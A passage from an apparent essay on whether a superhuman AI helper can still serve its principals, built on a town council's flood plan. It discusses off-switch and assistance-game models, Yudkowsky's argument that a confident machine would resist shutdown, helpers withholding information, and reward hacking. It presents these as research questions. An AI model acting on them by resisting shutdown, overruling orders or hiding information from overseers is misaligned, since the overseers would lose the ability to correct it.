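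Aims and means are hard to separate in practice. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that a principal cannot always specify exactly how to carry out a task. In its example, an AI agent told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. The principal never mentioned that she also wanted to avoid spending a lot of money on a cake, but she would at least notice the ticket on her bank statement.

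The side effects of the council's flood plan might be harder to notice. Suppose the second plan would slowly kill the trees in a park the townspeople love. If the helper told the councillors, they could weigh the trees against the floods without knowing why the plan worked. A helper that kept this from them would be deciding a question about the town's aims while appearing only to choose the means. A principal who leaves the means to a helper therefore still needs to hear about any effects she would care about.

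The Restatement's rules for agents who want to do something otherwise disloyal, such as competing with the principal, are a useful model here. The agent needs the principal's consent to a specific act or type of act. The agent must first disclose all the material facts that would reasonably affect her judgment, unless she has indicated that she already knows them or doesn't wish to. However, a superhuman helper might be the only one who knew all the effects of its plans, so it would also be choosing which to disclose.

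### When to use the power

The council can set the helper's aims, refuse its proposals and dismiss it. These powers might still have little effect, because the helper might not comply. Weber recalled that Frederick the Great's officials ignored his decrees abolishing serfdom as the passing ideas of an amateur. The councillors also might not know when to use their powers.

Suppose the councillors decide to dismiss the helper if there is a serious flood during their four-year term. If the second plan works as promised, they have only about a 2% chance of dismissing a good helper. A flood would be strong evidence against the plan, since it is nearly eight times as likely if the plan does nothing. But even if the plan does nothing and the yearly risk is still 4%, there is an 85% chance that the term will pass without a serious flood and they will keep a helper whose work was worthless.

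Ministers are usually better placed to judge the help they get, because they also hear from rival officials, journalists and patients who complain about waiting lists. Weber thought that officials welcomed a poorly informed parliament and guarded their secrets accordingly, but that private businesses could know more about their own fields than officials did. A superhuman helper might have no rivals with comparable knowledge.

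The political scientist Jane Mansbridge proposes a "selection model" of representation that relies less on the threat of dismissal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representatives in this model have their own reasons for doing what the people want. Voters who chose such a representative would have less need to watch and punish her. This would be attractive with a superhuman helper, but the council would have to recognise a helper with the right motives before appointing it, which might be as hard as judging its work.

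A helper can serve a principal who can't tell when to use her power over him. For example, a blind man might employ a valet to lay out his clothes. He asks for dark suits and can dismiss the valet whenever he likes, but if nobody else ever mentions the colours, he can't tell when he should. An honest valet who lays out dark suits is still serving him, because he follows the man's directions and tells him the truth. A valet who lays out whatever he pleases and says it is dark is not serving him, although the employer has the same powers over him. The power to set aims, refuse and dismiss is therefore not enough for service.

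The case changes if the valet also controls what the man asks for. He might prefer grey suits and falsely tell his employer that everyone has stopped wearing dark ones, until the employer orders grey. The valet would then be following directions that he had, in effect, given himself. A council that learned nearly everything it knew about its river from a superhuman helper could be in this position without realising it. The councillors would be directing the helper if it reported honestly, much as a minister directs the officials who brief her, but they would only be approving its decisions if it chose the facts to get the orders it wanted. They might issue the same orders in both cases and be unable to tell whether the helper was serving them.

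## What guides the helper when its options are beyond what people can imagine?

The blind man and his valet mean the same thing by "a dark suit", but a superhuman helper and its principals might not understand the words of an order in the same way. The helper could have options that nobody has a word for, and existing words might describe them badly. Even an honest helper that aimed only to obey would then have to decide what its orders meant.

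### Humans who work for ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, looks for a kind of obedience that would work across such a gap. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what they want, by the ants' own concepts. Humans who looked after ants as they themselves thought best would not count, because the ants would have no control over what happened. In seven short memoirs, the humans describe their work:

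1. The humans do only the jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease strikes, they have no theory of infection and do not know what to do.
2. The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers never wanted. The ants could not have foreseen the farms and could not understand them afterwards.
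3. The humans may study the world in their spare time, but they act for the ants only in the old ways, like an AI system that has learned to copy demonstrations. They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it.
4. The humans may only inform the ants, like an AI system that may only answer questions. They can tell the ants where food is, but they cannot explain infection.
5. The humans may act on their theories, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, which isn't enough, and an antifungal is off-limits.
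6. The humans may do anything that leaves the ants' sacred things alone, such as the structure of the ant hill. They turn planet after planet into defences for the ants, who can never leave Earth themselves because that would mean changing the hill.
7. The humans follow a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. On its advice they are accelerating some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. The Council's members disagreed about this, and there may be no right answer, since an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant.

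If the humans may help only in ways the ants can understand, they cannot give the ants an antifungal against the fungus, even though it might save colonies that the ants presumably want to survive. The ants could judge some help by its results, since they can presumably tell a thriving colony from a dying one. The humans who protect the sacred ant hill roughly meet that standard. Conitzer objects that these ants miss opportunities they might have liked, while much of the universe ends up serving one species on one planet. He allows that people might settle for something like this, provided they admit what they are giving up.

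Conitzer also suspects that many AI alignment researchers are not picturing so wide a gap. They may expect AI that is slightly better than people at everything, AI that is far ahead in speed or engineering but behind in other ways, or AI that imitates people superbly without understanding much. Some may be thinking of a system that is not superintelligent but could build one that is. Others may imagine an AI that surpasses people intellectually but does not know what it is like to be human. Such an AI might need to keep learning from people, so its principals would have something to contribute, unlike the ants.

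If AI were only slightly ahead, people could still weigh in on its decisions, given enough time and help. Conitzer doubts that it would stop there, because humans appeared very recently and it would be surprising if they were already near the limit of possible intelligence. He finds it more plausible that people could keep using language and culture to understand more. But this would keep the gap small only if human brains could eventually understand everything important, and he sees no basis for confidence that they could. He notes that people have had quantum physics for a century and still have little intuitive grasp of it.

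### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, rejects the comparison with insects. He argues that all thinking is computation, that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other, and that a human brain is such a computer. So people can think anything an AI can, given enough speed and memory, and technology can supply both.

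In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on this by asking whether people at the lowest level of literacy could learn quantum computing. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at that level, which meant that they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said they could learn it, apart from people with serious brain damage, though they might have to learn much of a culture first. He compared them to an acquaintance, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it.

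Deutsch and Conitzer disagree less than they seem to. Deutsch relies on technology to bring human brains up to the machine's speed and memory, whereas Conitzer assumes that people keep roughly the brains they have and only talk to the AI. With those brains, no one could understand a plan that took three hundred years to explain, even if every step were simple.

Running a computation is also different from understanding it. A clerk with enough time and paper could work through a chess program by hand and play superbly without knowing why any move was good. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, which a brain could run if someone installed the right program. But he told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind too, after intricate changes to its neurons. If that is what "in principle" means, then apes can in principle understand quantum mechanics, but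 this doesn't help any actual ape understand it.

Deutsch may well be right that people can eventually understand any explanation. But a council that has to choose a flood defence this year cannot yet follow the second plan, and it will give its orders in the terms it has now.

### When the words of an order stop fitting

Suppose a modern doctor travels back to 1600, and a patient tells him to restore the balance of her humours, the four fluids that doctors then believed governed health. He could not obey her, because there is no such balance to restore. But he could obey an instruction to bring down her fever, because they can both recognise a fever even if they disagree about its cause.

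*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the same problem in machines. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its programmers may define its goal in terms of that model. If the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no clear boundaries, so it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

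De Blanc's partial solution is to translate the goal. If *U* scores the states of the old model and φ turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, then the new scores are

*U*_new = *U* ∘ φ

The agent scores a new state by looking up the old states it most resembles. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same result as the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

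He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's original model of the corridor has four places, but the corridor turns out to have five. The best translation his program found matched each old end with the corresponding new end, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

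Other goals would be harder to translate. Suppose the original goal had been the third place from the left. Under De Blanc's numbers, the agent would then go to the fourth of the five places, because that is next to the right-hand end, just as the third place was in the old model. This would suit someone who had wanted the agent next to the right-hand end, but not someone who had wanted it two steps from the left. Both people would have given the same order before the discovery, so the agent cannot work out which of them it is working for by comparing the models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

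John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the difficulty affects human values generally. People care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers. Wentworth calls these things latent variables. People want them to really be a certain way, and not just to believe that they are. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts, for example, wants ghosts to really be happy, but there are no ghosts. An AI system that used her model of the world would make bad predictions, but its own model might contain nothing that matches her wish.

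Many concepts survive a change of model. Wentworth says that a tree is a pattern found all over the Earth, and that even an alien with a very different view of the world could recognise it, because examining one tree tells you something about the next. But asking people to compare outcomes is an unreliable way to learn what their concepts refer to. In another of his examples, an AI system shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when mass graves appear in the news, and the system concludes that people prefer mass killings to go unreported.

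A promising reply, in the first comment under Wentworth's post, is that nobody should impose a translation from outside. People often find that something they valued does not exist, the commenter points out. Chinese emperors, for example, claimed to rule by the mandate of heaven, and people who stopped believing in the mandate had to decide what they still wanted from a ruler. The commenter suggests that an AI system should learn which methods people would endorse for revising their ideas.

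The council could revise its ideas in this way too. Suppose it orders its helper to prevent floods but leave the river alone. The councillors are thinking of dams and dredging, whereas the second plan would change the ground upstream in a way they have no concept for. Their order doesn't settle whether this counts as leaving the river alone. But the helper could tell them that the river will look the same and rise more slowly after rain, and they could decide whether they mind. They would then be giving a new order, not discovering what the old one had meant. If the helper could not describe the change in terms they understood, it could not work out what to do by obeying them. It would have to drop the plan, as the humans had to go without the antifungal, or use its own judgment about what the councillors wanted.

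### What people would want if they knew more

The time-travelling doctor would probably ignore the humours and treat the fever, because his patient would want that if she knew what was wrong with her. He would be following her informed preferences. People rely on something similar whenever they consult an expert. Deutsch told the writer Sam Harris (2016) in *Surviving the Cosmos* that when he sees a doctor, he assumes the recommendation came from much the same process he would have used himself, had he been present at every stage.

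The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential account of informed preferences in two 1986 papers, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*. Railton compares a person, A, with A+, the same person with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances who makes no mistakes in reasoning. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's position.

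Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed person (A+) would want for his actual self (A), not what A+ would want for himself, because their needs differ. For example, A+ would not need a map, but would want A to carry one.

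Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies a similar idea to a superintelligent AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky thinks giving Fred box A would not help him, and the three-year-olds who withheld the broken cup would presumably agree. He calls Fred's wish for the diamond his volition and his choice of box A his decision.

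Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on the volition of humankind as a whole. It would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where these wishes agreed strongly enough. He intended this as a starting point that people's volition could replace with something better, not as a permanent government.

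He also describes three ways in which a volition can be a poor guide. Spread means the volition is unpredictable, as when a person might come to want any of several things. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone will complain whether or not she gets a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find her own volition incomprehensible.

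Distance therefore roughly measures how far people are from being able to judge what the AI does for them. The Council in Conitzer's memoir works at a very great distance from the ants. If Deutsch is right, no human volition is completely out of reach, but reaching some could still take more than a lifetime of education.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more cautious as distance and spread grew, and to listen for "no" more readily than "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake they have, but might not be a good reason to fill their lives with it. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely or ask a programmer rather than guess. Later in the same essay, he became less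 sure that the starting design should include the rules about how strongly people must agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the proposal only to people extremely confident they can align an advanced AI with complicated targets.

### Comparing every life

Lonnie-Plus needed only one or two extra facts, but to say which of all possible lives would be best for Lonnie, he would need to know what each was like. The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could know this in the way the theory requires.

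Reading descriptions of the lives would not be enough, because some experiences are hard to appreciate without having them. Living the lives one after another would not work either. Part of what it is like to be an Amish farmer, for example, may be not knowing much about the alternatives, and someone who remembered a career in nightclubs could not experience that. Perhaps a person could live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end. But he would have judged things differently in each life, and it is unclear why his judgment just after recovering the memories should be the reliable one.

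Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What someone can appreciate depends on her character. A timid woman might have to become bolder to appreciate a life of danger, and she might then no longer feel the appeal of safety. Someone who could appreciate everything might need incompatible traits. Even if such a person were possible, she might be so different from the timid woman that the timid woman would have no reason to take her advice.

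The best reply is that a helper seldom needs to rank whole lives. To choose between the flood plans, it needs to know how the councillors would weigh fewer floods against losing the trees in the park. It could consider many ways of informing the councillors, and act only if nearly all of them led to the same conclusion. Then it wouldn't matter that no version of any councillor knew everything. Yudkowsky's spread can serve as this test, since a volition that depended on the order in which someone learned things would have a large spread and should count for less.

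This reply works well for floods and fevers but badly for options that would greatly change the people who took them, such as living for a thousand years or acquiring a new sense. Different ways of informing someone about these options would probably produce different answers, so a cautious helper would have to leave the choice open. A superhuman helper may have many such options, so informed preferences would guide it least in the choices where people most need help.

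### Why the better-informed self should decide

Suppose a helper could work out exactly what a fully informed Lonnie would want. David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why this should matter. We usually have a good reason to prefer judgments that people make in good conditions. We trust a witness who saw a car in daylight over one who saw it at night, because daylight made her better at detecting the colour the car already had. If a person's good exists independently of what she wants, information can similarly help her detect what is good for her. But then her preferences are only evidence about her good, and a helper with better evidence could ignore them.

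Defenders of informed preferences usually hold that these preferences make things good for a person, which leaves nothing for the extra information to help her detect. They therefore need another reason not to go by the wishes she actually has. Enoch objects that it is ad hoc to reply that actual wishes sometimes give the wrong results, as they did with the milk, because this adds information to the theory just to get the verdicts we already wanted.

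Yudkowsky argues that people should care about their volitions because anything they already care about, including any moral argument they find convincing, comes from the same human psychology that the AI would extrapolate. This isn't a sufficient reason, because anything a skilled salesman could talk someone into would also come from her psychology, and that gives her no reason to want it.

Sobel gave a better reply to Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). People want things because of what they think those things are like, and information lets their wants respond to what the things are really like. Fred's case shows why appealing to informed wants isn't ad hoc. He already wants the diamond, so his informed wish for box B gets its authority from the wish he has now. Similarly, if someone wishes she were less cruel, a helper that discounts what she wants out of cruelty is relying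 on her own wish.

However, this reply gives informed preferences authority only to the extent that the person's actual aims support them. If a long education would make Fred lose interest in diamonds and want to be a monk, his present wish for a diamond is no reason to send him to a monastery. He may also want to become wiser, which would give his wiser self some authority, but he could reasonably want to do so through his own efforts. So the reply is strongest when the helper corrects factual mistakes, and becomes weaker as the extrapolation changes what the person cares about.

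Conitzer thinks that the alignment of superintelligent AI may depend on whether moral facts exist. If they do, people might feel more comfortable entrusting themselves to an AI that could discover them. But he adds that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. An AI that did this might be acting rightly, but nobody would say it was assisting humanity.

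### What behaviour leaves open

To extrapolate anyone's wishes, a helper needs to know what she wants now, and it might try to learn this by watching what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching is not enough. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which scores what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her good sense and all her biases. Her behaviour, π, is what the planner does with the reward:

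*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose the helper knows π perfectly and so can predict what she will do in every situation. It still cannot recover *R*, because any reward function fits her behaviour if paired with a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.

Suppose a woman says she wants to give up smoking but smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She might want to be healthy but be weak-willed. She might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, including saying that she wants to give up. She might want nothing and behave this way anyway. Or she might hate everything she does and always choose what she hates. All four theories predict the same behaviour, including what she says.

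A helper that cannot rule out any reward function always risks doing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could. For example, if it must choose between two plans and has no idea which one the person it is helping wants, it can do no better than toss a coin.

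When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that choosing the simplest theory doesn't help here. The sensible theory of the smoker is complicated, because it has to specify which temptations she gives in to and by how much. The theory that she wants to do exactly what she does needs hardly anything beyond a description of her behaviour. Worse, for any sensible theory there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and plans in the opposite way. A helper that believed this opposite theory would work against her as hard as it could.

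Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give the best reply. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. One might be that people who scream are usually not enjoying themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest. Assistance games, the mathematical models in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences it is uncertain about, also need some assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour.

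So the result leaves open whether a helper can know what people want, but it shows that somebody has to supply the assumptions, and people do not agree about all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Still, a principal who could not follow a superhuman helper's reasoning might be able to check some of its assumptions about her. For example, the smoker can object to an assumption that she enjoys failing to quit, even though she can't follow a model of her brain.

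### The person and the theory

Yudkowsky thought one advantage of his proposal was that humankind would never hand its destiny to "an external god". People's immediate decisions would carry some weight in determining their volition. As people became wiser and their decisions came closer to their volitions, the system would turn into direct voting. But until then, if a person's decision would predictably horrify her future self, the future self's judgment might prevail.

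Yudkowsky did not want people to overrule each other in this way. If Fred has heard the argument for box B and still disagrees, he says, "that settles it", because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. But he would not apply the rule to genies. He thinks a genie that warned Fred that his wish was deadly, then granted it because Fred insisted, would be little better than a murder weapon.

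A better extrapolator would make fewer mistakes, but Fred might have no way of knowing that he had one. He can open the boxes to see who was right, but he has no similar way to check a helper's claim that he would want something incomprehensible after a thousand years of reflection.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI went ahead and answer only yes or no. He was unsure about this, because even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today. He pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000. A Last Judge from 1800 might have stopped the abolition of slavery. But without a Last Judge, nobody outside the AI could stop it if its theory of humankind was wrong.

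A helper that follows someone's informed preferences may be helping her, since it may get her what she is really after. Whether it also answers to her depends on what happens when she says no. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that no refusal can prove the helper's theory of her wrong, because the helper can always put the refusal down to her irrationality. A helper that overrules the council's vote for the wall on these grounds is answering only to its own theory of the councillors, even if the theory is true. It would be answering to the councillors if it built the wall, though the town would probably have more floods.

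## What do mathematical models of assistance assume about the person helped?

A helper that can attribute any refusal to its principal's irrationality needs a reason to accept a refusal. Assistance games can provide one, because the machine in these models does not know what the person wants and can learn something about it from her refusal.

### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a person and a robot. At each step both of them act, and both receive the same reward:

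*r*(*s*, *a*_person, *a*_robot; θ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, the two *a*'s are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ is a set of numbers describing what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Both try to maximize the total reward. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to get her coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

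Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a woman wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, because she slightly prefers them. But a robot that assumed she was simply making what she preferred would make 90 more, and her 92 paperclips would be worth about 47.8. If she instead makes one of each, a robot that infers she values them about equally will make 50 of each, and her items will be worth 51.

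Much of the later work aims to make such games easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) looks for strategies that a robot can compute while working with someone, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn to play nearly as well as possible. Both papers still assume that the person knows her own goal.

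The woman with the paperclips is also unusually well placed in other ways. Her wants do not change. She sees the state of the world and everything the robot does, and she must know what its actions will lead to in order to play well. She can therefore judge the help by understanding it, and the robot lacks only knowledge of θ. A superhuman helper, by contrast, would know far more than she did about the effects of its actions, and she might not know what she wanted among options she had never imagined.

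### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a smaller game to ask when a robot has reason to let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. *U* may be negative, and the robot does not know what it is. It has three choices:

1. It can act at once, which gives her *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
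3. It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her *U*, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

Suppose she always chooses correctly. She will let the action through when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so waiting gives her max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. A robot that doesn't wait can only go by the average, E[*U*]. It will act if the average is positive and switch itself off if not, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worse:

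E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

This holds because max(*U*, 0) is never less than either *U* or 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0, and therefore at least the larger of the two. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because her decision depends on whether *U* is positive, which the robot does not know.

Real people make mistakes, and a simple case shows how many the robot can tolerate. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether that means blocking a good action or approving a bad one. If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she approves it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she approves it anyway:

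10*p*(1 − ε) − 10(1 − *p*)ε = 10(*p* − ε)

If it acts alone, it can expect 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is 10(2*p* − 1). So when *p* is at least one half, waiting is better only if ε is below 1 − *p*. (When *p* is lower, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and waiting is better if ε is below *p*.)

A robot should therefore wait for a person only if she errs less often than it would by acting alone, which means less than 40% of the time if it is 60% sure of its action and less than 5% if it is 95% sure. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and the person is wrong one time in ten. For the 60% robot, waiting is worth an average of 5 and acting alone 2, whereas for the 95% robot, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting alone 9. A superhuman helper might be 99.9% sure, and should then wait only for a person who makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand. The council would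 err far more often than that when judging a flood plan it cannot follow. If the councillors' judgment is no better than a coin toss, waiting for them is worth half as much as going ahead.

In this model, the principal's judgment therefore matters only as evidence about *U*. If an instrument predicted *U* better than she did, the robot would do better to consult the instrument, and it would make no difference that the house or the town was hers.

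In the off-switch game, the robot needs a principal who can judge well in order to defer to her, but not in order to help her. A robot that ignores an incompetent principal may still help her a great deal, but it has no reason to let her stop it. The principal doesn't have to understand the help to judge it well. A homeowner who knows nothing about roofs but has a reliable surveyor will make few mistakes, which is enough to give the robot a reason to defer to her.

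Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a more general formula. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then the advantage of waiting over its next best choice is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

In this formula, π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. If her decisions had nothing to do with *U*, π′ would be zero and the robot could never gain by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

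A robot that is very unsure of itself may defer to people, but if it knows nothing about what they want, it cannot tell which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot's options multiply. An overconfident robot may defer too little. Suppose a good action earns 10 and a bad one loses 10, and a robot is 95% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time. If the person overseeing it errs one time in ten, the robot will act alone and earn 2 on average, when it could have earned 5 by waiting for her decision. To correct this, she would need to know that the robot's confidence was misplaced, which she may be no better able to judge than the action itself.

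### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked the same question about orders. In each round of their model, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, but the robot may take a different one. Her orders are imperfect, but the worse an action is for her, the less likely she is to order it. One robot always obeys her. Another uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then takes the best action according to that estimate.

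Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot of the second kind never does worse, on average, than the obedient one. It follows every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more it eventually gains by disobeying her, though it also learns more slowly because her orders give it less information. Their example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

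Even when this robot follows every order, it does so because the orders are good evidence of what would be best, not because the person gave them. It therefore does not obey in Wolff's sense.

These proofs assume that the robot has an accurate model of the person. In simulations with ten actions to choose from, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model that left out some of the things the person cared about, and found that it could then do worse than the obedient robot. The council's helper, for example, might have a model that covered floods and costs but not the councillors' wish to be able to repair their own defences. It would then treat an order to build the wall as a mistake and overrule them. Including features the person doesn't care about does much less damage, because it makes the robot more obedient and the robot still eventually learns what matters. Milli and colleagues therefore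 advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for one kind of robot to detect that its model is too simple. Nearly any single order makes sense for somebody, so a robot that has heard only one order should nearly always be willing to follow it. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it heard. If it would have refused too many, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary version when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

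The test partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, since it lets the robot conclude that its own model is at fault, not the person. But the robot can conclude this only because its designers have assumed that the person's mistakes are random. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### A machine with nothing left to learn

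*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for the off-switch result. The machine's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, the person's interventions must be informative, and the machine must have no other way of getting the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted the third condition. If the machine has another source, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

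Yudkowsky and others have turned this into a general objection, which *updated deference* sets out at length. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay, gives a simpler version. A machine thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine now knows that blue paperclips are wrong, but if it picks one of the other two products, it has only an even chance of being right. It may do better to let people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves. But it would do better still to prevent the shutdown, find out which of the remaining products people want, and make that. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist from the beginning.

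Designers cannot easily keep the machine deferring to people by making it believe that it will never learn what they want. It has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour reflects what they want, and in that case it can learn what they want by watching them. If some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it will eventually act on the average of the remaining possibilities, just as it would act on a fixed goal.

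The essay quotes several replies from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors. He argued that preventing a shutdown in order to keep watching is itself an action, so the machine should propose it and wait unless the action is guaranteed to be harmless. He also argued that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its starting assumptions had ruled out the truth. If they ruled out the exact truth but allowed something very close, he said, people might get 99.9% of what they wanted, which would probably be far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that every rule anyone knows how to write for learning human values would end up far from them. He added that a machine could stop asking while still uncertain, if it expected further evidence not to be worth the effort of getting it.

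Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up badly wrong about what people want, with nobody able to correct it. They agree more about what would happen to people's power to refuse. Russell accepts that a machine already certain of what a person will decide is indifferent between asking her and going ahead. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce a machine that did what people wanted, but says the machine still would not let them shut it down. Such a machine might help people better than any servant could, but it would not be serving them, because they could no longer direct it.

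Some researchers have looked for ways to make a machine defer to people without relying on its uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that gives some objectives absolute priority over others, and provably makes a machine accept correction even if it is sure of its goal. If accepting correction comes first, the machine does so whether or not the people correcting it are right. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) keeps the uncertainty but also says that an AI system should preserve the channels through which its principal can correct, redirect or stop it.

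### Hiding things from the principal

In the original assistance game both players can see everything that happens. A superhuman helper would usually see much more than its principal. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, if only the helper has surveyed the ground upstream, the councillors' refusal may show only that the plan looks bad without the survey.

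*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines how a helper that shares its principal's goals would affect the information she receives. Often it would inform her. In one example, a helper installs software on a distant computer that keeps no record of errors, and the installation has an even chance of failing. The principal can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a record, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should not run it. If the helper turns on error messages before installing the software, she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the average to +0.5. A helper that shares her reward should therefore reveal the errors, though one trained to win her approval might have a reason to hide them.

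However, Emmons and colleagues prove that such a helper sometimes gains by interfering with what she sees, that is, by giving her less information when it could have given her more without giving up anything else. They find three reasons for it to do this.

The helper may know something that it cannot tell the person directly. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program, some of which will not work with her other software. The helper knows which versions are incompatible, and its best move is to leave them off the list. If she knows that it does this, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. The helper has no need to hide anything if it can tell her which versions to avoid, but Emmons and colleagues point out that explanations take time and that she may not understand them, which would often be the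 case with a superhuman helper.

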